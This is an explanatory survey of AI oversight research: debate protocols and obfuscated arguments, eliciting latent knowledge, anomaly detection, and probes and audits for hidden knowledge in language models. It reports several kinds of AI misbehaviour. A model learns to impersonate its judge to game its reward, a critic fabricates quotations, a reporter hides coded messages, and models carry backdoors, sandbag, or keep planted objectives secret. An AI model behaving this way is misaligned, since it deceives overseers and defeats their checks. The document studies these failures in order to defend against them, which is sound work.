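In these experiments, the overseer had one layer of assistants. The results support the claim that a model can help a person judge, but they don't show that the help stays honest when each generation of assistants trains the next. OpenAI's researchers also turned to weak-to-strong generalisation, a separate approach to the same problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one.

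### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Debate has attracted the most sustained work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents against each other. They take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Beth Barnes, who also worked on this method, told Filan that debate was "pretty closely related" to iterated amplification.

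Amplification and debate use the same kind of tree. If every question splits into three for ten levels, the bottom level has 59,049 questions. Amplification has to answer them all, at least implicitly. In a debate, the agents follow one path of ten steps towards the point where they disagree, and the person judges only the last step. This shortcut is needed because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a calculation that is short for an AI system can be impossibly long in a form people can check.

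Irving and colleagues proved that this method would let a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so would always know where an opponent's mistake was.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported what happened when people debated physics problems. Barnes and Christiano first found ordinary tricks and ways to stop them. For example, a dishonest debater could use a vague word and decide later what it had meant, so they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. They had no answer to what they called obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

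Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably tell which one to attack without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain an error they can't locate.

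Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is harder than testing. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats the process. After 20 such subclaims, a debater with a wrong answer can expect about ten false ones to build on, each of which looked reasonable.

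If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If an argument could fail only when a quarter of its steps were wrong, checking ten at random would expose a failed argument about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and that many important decisions have no such argument. They thought this might limit amplification too, since a team of copies would have to do the same search.

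### The prover and the estimator

The main proposed repair changes what the honest side has to do. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed, a debate has five steps:

1. The prover, Alice, answers a question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
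4. She splits that subclaim, and Bob gives new probabilities. If these don't fit his earlier one, Alice gains points, provided she named the right direction.
5. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false and rates the whole argument as wrong. Alice can score only by pointing to a probability that is too high or too low, which she can't do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her gains in this way and needs only moderately more computing power than hers.

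An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A mathematical proof is usually unstable because one bad step can ruin it, so the team suggested sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker.

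An unstable argument makes an honest Alice lose but doesn't let a dishonest one win, so the protocol gains safety by rejecting some true conclusions. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrects the error.

Other assumptions matter more for training. The person's judgement at the last step has to be correct, although the team lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The bound on Bob's computing power grows roughly eightfold with every extra subclaim. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the true answers. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it.

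In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to debate questions about long texts. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way such models learn, but the model was tiny by 2026 standards and sometimes failed to state a valid probability. They also trained the estimator directly on correct answers, which the theory assumes nobody has. Their result suggests that the protocol is hard to put into practice, but does not refute it.

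Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) later improved the theory in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* by replacing the probabilities with a simpler rule. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to examine. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong for her to lack a majority, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a lie by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn her claim, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive.

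With five levels of such splits, Bob catches a false claim about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 debates, whereas the full tree has about 9.5 billion endings. The guarantee covers each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only its answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues had earlier shown, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), that if a circuit of a million logic gates can answer a question, a judge needs to inspect only about 23 bits of a debate over it. That figure covers only the judge's work, whereas obfuscated arguments are hard because of the work they demand from the debaters.

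### What debate did in training

The most encouraging experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge alone decided the reward. In debate training, the model being trained also took a second role, criticising each solution before the judge decided. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

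Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed near its peak. The peak without a critic was 72.6%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

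The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

Other experiments suggest that the judge matters as much as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger debaters and weaker judges. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, but the researchers did not use debate for training.

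In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as AI judges. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single AI adviser, which might be defending either statement, didn't help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The human result supports debate, but guessing would have given 50%, so a developer could not yet rely on a single reader's verdict.

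In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their post on the experiment, DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI to judge the next, while people write the rules and audit the results instead of serving as the regular judges. They keep only the solver's first answer, and they accept that the critic may lie if this produces better solutions. They want a reward that is harder to cheat, whereas Barnes and Christiano had wanted a method that would tell people everything a model knows.

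Debate has kept more of amplification's safety argument than any other successor, and its researchers have made that argument more exact. They have replaced the hope that alignment would pass from one round to the next with proofs about games. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still assume that the models are not so misaligned at the start that they would collude against the judge.

### The loop as a way to build stronger models

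Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, used both the two steps of Christiano's method and his name for it. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five language models that the company said it had trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", starting from existing Llama and Qwen models. In each cycle, the model uses extra computation to reach a better answer, then learns to produce that answer more directly. A footnote lists step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses as examples of the extra computation.

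In the notation used earlier, the company's loop is

M(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(M(n))).

Deep Cogito's account leaves out the H in Christiano's formula, Amplify(H, M(n)). H is the person from whom the model was supposed to learn what counts as a good answer. Deep Cogito presented freedom from the overseer's limits as the method's main attraction. Christiano also wanted to exceed what a person can do alone, but he wanted the person to stay in charge of the team.

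Deep Cogito called its method an alignment strategy, but its evidence was scores on standard capability tests. It reported that its largest model at the time outperformed Llama 3.3 of the same size, and that a small team had developed the models in about 75 days. In July 2025, *Cogito v2 Preview* extended the method to models of up to 671 billion parameters, which learned to internalise their reasoning instead of searching for longer. These results measure capability, so they neither support nor undermine Christiano's claim that alignment can survive repeated amplification and distillation.

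Many developers now train reasoning models on the models' own improved answers without calling it amplification. Whether it is amplification depends on where the improvement comes from. If a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, the model learns from an outside score, as AlphaGo Zero did from the rules of Go. This resembles the amplification loop, but the overseer is a fixed checker that never improves. If the model reasons for longer, scores its own attempts and learns from the ones it rates highly, it is amplifying itself in the broad sense Christiano used in 2016, which required only a way to make a system somewhat better.

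Christiano had hoped that a well-meaning system would stay well-meaning if it was given longer to think. Simple forms of self-improvement do not ensure this. Like voting among copies, training a model on the majority choice among its own attempts strengthens whatever it already does more than half the time. This makes a model that usually answers correctly more accurate, but it also makes a model that usually flatters the user flatter more. A test of ability would measure only the change in accuracy.

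## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and why did he turn to it?

Christiano's main doubt about amplification was that a model may have knowledge that no amount of splitting questions into smaller ones would bring out. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say. Developers can check its predictions by listening to her. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check statements about her thoughts, so developers have no reliable way to train the model to report them.

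He called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model that learns to answer checkable questions also gets it right, and inaccessible otherwise. A bank statement is accessible, for instance, but how much money the customer really has may not be. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* compares the problem to a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. A network there could predict the planets' positions accurately without giving anyone a theory of why they move.

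Splitting questions doesn't help much with knowledge of this kind. In the discussion below his 2021 essay *My research methodology*, Christiano explained that a team of copies would need the intermediate results of the learning process to justify what a network had learned. If two copies each studied half the data, for example, they would have to combine summaries of both halves. These intermediate results may be too large for a model to memorise and take too much computation to recompute for every question. He had identified this gap in 2020 as a concrete case of the kind of obstruction he worried about in 2016.

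He expected people who did without inaccessible facts to lose out to AI systems that used them. He compared such people to a company that makes every decision by testing easily measured results, and so lets its code decay and uses up its customers' goodwill because neither shows up in the tests. He also thought the odds favored the AI systems, because people need access to one particular fact, whether a plan is good for them, while an AI system could become dangerous by pursuing any long-term goal it can measure.

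### When he changed his mind

Until mid-2017, Christiano thought something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental new ingredients. MIRI didn't publish Yudkowsky's critique until May 2018, so the published version can't have caused this change. Christiano was mostly doing applied work at the time, which he said was a large part of why his views had stopped changing so quickly.

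He also denied returning to theory because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready. He had left theory to help start applied work, and went back for several reasons. In June 2020 he still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to develop further, although he doubted that it or debate could be a complete solution. He therefore left amplification to work on a problem it could not solve alone, without concluding that critics had refuted amplification.

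### Planning for the worst case

In *My research methodology*, Christiano looked for training methods that would work whatever neural networks turn out to learn. He rejected a method as soon as he could tell one plausible story in which it either produced a system that strategically deceived people and resisted correction, or cost too much to compete with unsafe methods. Finding one such story is quicker than working out fully how a method behaves in practice, so he could test many ideas on paper. He also feared that a method might work on human-level systems but fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to invent another.

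His stories could be far-fetched, but they had to be consistent. In one, an AI system predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom. Christiano dropped that version because no computer could run a detailed simulation of a world that contained the computer itself. He kept the objection the story raised, though, because he found that it also applied to a less extreme system.

He put the chance of finding a method that survived this treatment at 25% to 50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that there would be no big theoretical insight and only experiments would matter.

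Christiano compared his approach to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told stories about how a secret might leak before they had exact definitions. Wei Dai asked why this comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually think of the attacks that a security proof leaves out, and that people fail to prevent them mainly because security is a low priority. He didn't expect a proof of safety for AI. At most, he hoped for a convincing argument in which people had failed to find a flaw after several years of trying. Their failure would be weaker evidence of safety if they all shared the same blind spot.

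### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021, ARC released its first major report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it, so an AI system does.

The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor, people judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence that looks best to them. In practice, a second model would learn to predict people's judgements.

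A thief could put a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. The footage would look the same as if the diamond were safe, so people would rate both futures equally, and the system could choose actions that let the theft happen. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors did not want to rely on adding sensors faster than the system could find ways round them.

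The predictor must have inferred that somebody would tamper with the camera, or it could not have predicted the footage. This is latent knowledge, information that the model uses but doesn't report, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the model to report it. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

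This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator says what the predictor believes. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in the room, the translator finds the diamond among those points and says where it is. A human simulator says what a person watching the footage would conclude.

| Case | Footage | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
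|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, in training | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft, in training | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Undetectable theft, not in training | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and nobody can put that row into the training data because people would label it wrongly. Both therefore get the same score in training, and which one emerges depends on details of the algorithm. Mistakes in the labels would favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, a simulator that copies their mistakes can match all 1,000 labels, but an accurate translator matches only 990.

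Christiano and his co-authors had no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something. They considered only clear failures, where the predictor predicts the footage by modeling the diamond's replacement with a fake, but the reporter answers that the diamond is still there. They also wanted a solution that needed little more computation than training the predictor alone.

### Builder and breaker

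The report turned Christiano's method into a game. One researcher, the builder, proposes a way to train an honest reporter. Another, the breaker, describes a possible world in which the training would produce a dishonest one. If the builder can't show that this world is implausible, they need a new proposal.

The breaker usually assumes that both people and the predictor reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked facts in which the probability of each depends on others. For instance, whether the camera shows a diamond depends on whether there is a diamond and whether there is a screen. A method meant to work in every case has to work in this simple one, even though real networks are messier.

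The builder hires a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool observers, and label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and says the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't and labels the footage accordingly. In training, a reporter that imitated the observer would get this example wrong, while a direct translator would get it right.

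The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the translator. But if the AI system one day fooled the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows, the reporter would say the diamond was safe.

The builder could give the operator AI assistants, as in amplification. Christiano and his co-authors assume for the sake of argument that amplification or debate works perfectly, so that honest assistants could teach people new science. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with less computation than any process people can follow. Training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computation than training one only to predict the shape. Assistants trained with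 the same amount of computation as the predictor would then know less than it does, and a plan could take advantage of that gap.

This makes the case against amplification clearer than it was in 2020. Even if amplification did everything its supporters promised, it could still leave people with a human simulator. Christiano and his co-authors still included amplification in their rough plan for using a solution to ELK, in which an amplified person would score possible futures.

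**The builder penalizes computation.** Better data had not separated the direct translator from the human simulator, so the builder tries to favor the honest reporter, the direct translator, by penalizing computation. Suppose the predictor works out events in the order they happen, and the reporter loses points for every calculation it makes or has to wait for. A thief takes the diamond at noon behind a fake screen, and at one o'clock the screen tears. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone once the predictor has reached noon. The human simulator loses more points because it has to wait until the predictor reaches one o'clock to find out whether a viewer would notice.

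The breaker now imagines a more careful thief, who rigs the camera at eleven so that it will show a diamond whatever happens, and decides later whether to steal the real one. Once the camera is rigged, a viewer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A dishonest reporter can output "yes" as soon as it computes either that the diamond will be safe or that the viewer will think so, so it never has to answer later than an honest reporter and can sometimes answer earlier. If answering earlier saves any work during training, training may select the dishonest reporter.

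The report describes several other penalties and a counterexample to each. Christiano and his co-authors were encouraged anyway, because the counterexamples had become more complicated and no longer seemed to share one underlying cause. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that someone could solve ELK in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to take the builder's role. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample so far. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it. A major aim was to help people understand the problem well enough to start working on it. The contest closed on 15 February 2022.

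The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 it had offered for the best ideas.

The most popular winning strategy was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI system. A direct translator passes on facts about the room that the footage doesn't show, so its answers should help a second model more than a simulator's would. The *ELK contest submission* by Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma used a version of this strategy. In it, the predictor has to make its predictions from the reporter's output, so leaving out information makes the predictions worse.

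The breaker replied that the reporter could hide messages in its answers. If there are 20 yes-or-no questions that people can't settle, a dishonest reporter can choose among more than a million combinations of answers and use its choice as a code. The second model then gets the information it needs from answers that are false. Another entrant, in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, agreed that this was the biggest flaw in a similar proposal. ARC gave prizes to versions that blocked the simple codes, for example by checking that answers were consistent with one another. To break these versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide messages in details that nothing else depends on, such as events on the far side of the moon.

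*ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists a $20,000 prize for Sam Marks, who proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, over a series of thefts, a thief might put up the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of video. A human simulator reports each theft until the screen goes up too fast to see, then suddenly says the diamond is safe, while a direct translator gives nearly the same answer every time. But to use this difference, developers have to measure how similar two situations are inside the predictor. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would change abruptly too.

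Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to the Alignment Research Center, but most explored approaches its researchers had already considered. The contest helped bring people to the problem more than it helped solve it. The similarity of the entries is also slight evidence that the researchers had not missed an easy answer.

### Looking for a different cause

In November 2022, Christiano described a new approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers would collect trusted cases in which the diamond really was safe, rather than train a reporter to answer questions. They would then explain why the predictor forecasts in those cases that the diamond will appear on camera. When the predictor makes the same forecast in a new case, they would test whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, they would treat the case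 as suspicious.

Normally the camera keeps showing the diamond because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and built something that looks like it. The explanation also changes if the replica is perfect down to the last atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here someone removed the diamond and put an exact copy in its place.

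To put this more generally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output for an input x, such as the probability it gives that the diamond will be visible. Let E[f] be the average of that number over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, mechanistic anomaly detection asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the causes that operate in the trusted cases, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual processing, which a perfectly ordinary input can also set off.

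Filan, who interviewed Xu about the idea in 2023, presented it as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. Christiano hoped it would also catch a model that answers honestly in training because it needs to survive, and falsely later to help a rebellion. The same parts of the model may produce both sets of answers, but for different reasons. If the method raised an alarm, developers could shut the model down and retrain it, provided a shutdown was safe and they could tell what the model should have done. The method is less demanding than ELK because it only raises an alarm and doesn't answer people's questions.

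### False alarms

Trusted cases usually have several causes, and some of them may be bad without anyone knowing. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 90% of the trusted cases, the system stops a thief in 9.9%, and a thief secretly fools the camera in 0.1%. The developers can't tell which causes are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones account for less than 1% of cases. Any set of causes that covers at least 99% could therefore be the complete set of good ones. Christiano's cautious rule is to flag a new case if even one such set fails to explain it.

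If a thief fools the camera in the new case, the method flags it, because the first two causes cover 99.9% of the trusted cases but don't explain this one. If the system stops a thief, the method lets the case pass, because any set of causes that leaves out stopped thieves covers at most 90.1% of the trusted cases, which is too little for the set to count.

Suppose the system stopped a thief in only 0.5% of the trusted cases. A set of causes that omitted this one could still cover the other 99.5%, so the method would treat a successful defence as no less suspicious than a fooled camera. Christiano considered this a severe problem, because people want advanced AI systems partly for the new solutions they find, and the method might flag every such solution.

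He suggested fixing this by adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the system stops a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there, but if a thief tampers with both, they give normal readings because of the tampering. Developers could trace the two readings back to their nearest shared cause and check whether it is the usual one. ARC set this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

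Christiano also recommended an easier problem to researchers who wanted to run experiments. An attacker trains a model to behave normally except when its input contains a secret trigger, called a backdoor, and a defender has to recognise inputs that contain it. In the hardest version, the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses the backdoor. Other groups have since tried such methods on real models, for example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025).

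The theory still lacked a definition of "explanation". The definition could not require a proof, because nobody expected to prove why a large network behaves as it does. Christiano and his colleagues hoped to use heuristic arguments instead, and defining them took up about a third of ARC's research by late 2022. Even with a definition, someone would have to find the explanations inside trained networks, and he saw a good chance that this was impossible. He remained optimistic partly because every other approach to ELK seemed likely to fail on the same examples as his. In those examples, gradient descent could not find the honest reporter even if people supplied all the correct answers.

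## What have others found when they looked for hidden knowledge in real models?

ARC worked on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) mostly theoretically, because it wanted a method that would succeed whatever a network learned. Researchers elsewhere tested methods on existing language models. To score the results, they either asked questions whose answers they already knew or hid something in a model themselves. The original problem has no known answers to check against, because people watching the vault's footage can't tell that the diamond is gone.

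### Looking for truth without labels

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the text is true. Researchers usually train probes on examples with known answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train probes without such examples, since people may not know the answers that matter most.

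They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Let p⁺ be the probability, according to the probe, that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻ the same for the "No" version. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and his co-authors expected few features of a network other than truth to fit this pattern.

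Across five models and ten sets of questions, the CCS probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7% of the time. CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so the team reported whichever reading scored higher.

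In another test, the team put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused the model, rather than leading it to give answers it knew were wrong. The team did not test a model that was actively lying.

Burns and colleagues thanked Christiano for discussions and credited the ELK report with posing a similar problem. They set aside its requirement that a method work in the worst case and treated the problem as one that experiments on current models could help solve.

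A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the formula as well as truth does. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed". A probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every banana question, and the reverse for every shed question. Both terms of the loss are then zero, even though the probe's answer depends only on the question's last word.

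The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the team tested whether it would. They added "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, and trained probes to find out whether each review was positive. Two simpler methods that, like CCS, use no labels did no better than chance on the reviews and sorted them by the added word instead. CCS did the same in many of its 50 runs. When the team replaced the random words with a sentence saying what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes learned Alice's opinion.

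ARC had warned of a reporter that gives the answer a person would reach rather than the true one, and these probes similarly picked up what a fictional person believed. The paper cites ARC's ELK report, and Varma had entered the ELK contest. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that don't use labels to have the same trouble telling a model's own knowledge from a simulated character's.

This line of work continued after their result. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix for CCS, and in March 2026 Anthropic was still stress-testing ways to elicit knowledge without labels. But CCS had lost its main justification, the claim that truth has a structure few other features share.

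### Planted errors

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, recreated the vault in a few lines of Python for the main dataset in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). A list holds an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements then check the list's shine, its hardness and whether its description contains the word "Diamond". In some examples the diamond is gone but all three measurements look normal. For instance, the robber may have left an equally hard rock, while other code overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description.

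The team trained its detectors on easy examples, in which the measurements were always right, and harder ones, in which they might not be. The training data didn't include the true answers for the harder examples. The team scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real diamond above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault data. One trained a probe on cases where the three measurements disagreed, because disagreement is often a sign of failed tampering. The techniques did less well elsewhere. In stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, probes trained on the easy examples scored below 0.5, so what they had learned pointed the wrong way in the harder stories. No technique came close to a probe trained on the right answers at judging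 whether a program that passes its tests is really correct.

Roger and colleagues say the ELK report inspired the vault dataset, which they call the least realistic of their datasets. They wrote the tampering themselves, from 76 hard templates, so it contains only tricks that people had thought of.

Researchers at EleutherAI, an open research group, and the University of Washington planted errors in the models instead of the data. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For example, a model answering an addition problem as Bob accepts the result if its first digit is one too high.

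In the key test, a probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then tested on identifying the correct answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes had an average AUROC of 0.53 on these questions, and one with every advantage reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method recovered 75% of the difference, for an AUROC of about 0.79. CCS, trained on all the questions without labels as its inventors had intended, recovered only 15%.

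On Alice's questions, a probe that reports the correct answer and a probe that reports what the model is about to say get the same score, just as the honest and dishonest reporters do in the ELK report. Probes on the middle layers mostly turned out to report the correct answer, while those on later layers were less predictable. This was the most encouraging early result, but Bob follows a one-line rule, whereas the dishonest reporter that worried ARC works out in detail what a person would believe.

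Mallen and colleagues had no ties to ARC but describe their work as extending the ELK approach, which is good evidence that people outside ARC continued the proposal by name. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment on recurrent networks, which have a different design from transformers, and also credits the ELK report.

### Where anomaly detection stopped working

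Mallen and co-authors also tried the alternative Christiano suggested in 2022, flagging answers with an unusual internal cause. They fitted a detector to Alice's answers to easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's answers to hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

EleutherAI researchers later suspected that detectors were partly recognising the names. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, on nearly every task. The table gives the average AUROC across their detectors for five of the ten tasks.

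| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect for both models. On the other tasks, the Llama averages were close to chance. On three of those tasks, including the one about hemispheres, Llama had not really learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still mostly failed.

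Anthropic researchers had caught models with planted backdoors using a simple probe, but a similar probe, trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. Combining two families of detectors did not improve results, even though they made somewhat different mistakes. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks, but that the methods might suit low-stakes uses.

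They cite Christiano's 2022 proposal but tested a rough substitute for it. Their detectors measure how far a set of activations lies from the trusted ones, whereas Christiano's method depends on explaining the model's answers, which nobody could yet do for a language model. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against statistical outlier detection than against his idea.

### Planted objectives and secrets

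In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the first of a series of "auditing games". They trained a model to exploit known biases in the reward model that scores its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of them found it.

The fourth team had no access to the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, notes that the successful teams had relied heavily on samples of it. Developers have their own training data, but a goal that a model picks up by accident might not be traceable there. The game also used only one model, so three successes out of four are weak evidence of how often an audit would work.

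According to Anthropic, *AuditBench* provides 56 more models to practise on, each with a planted behaviour. Its designers trained the models to resist confessing, some more strongly than others, because a model that confesses when asked is too easy to audit. *AuditBench* also cites an earlier game in which auditors who could only talk to models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

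Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025) planted facts rather than objectives, building several kinds of secret-keeping model. Twenty play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without saying it. Others act on knowledge of the user's gender but deny having it. A third kind follows coded instructions hidden in its prompt.

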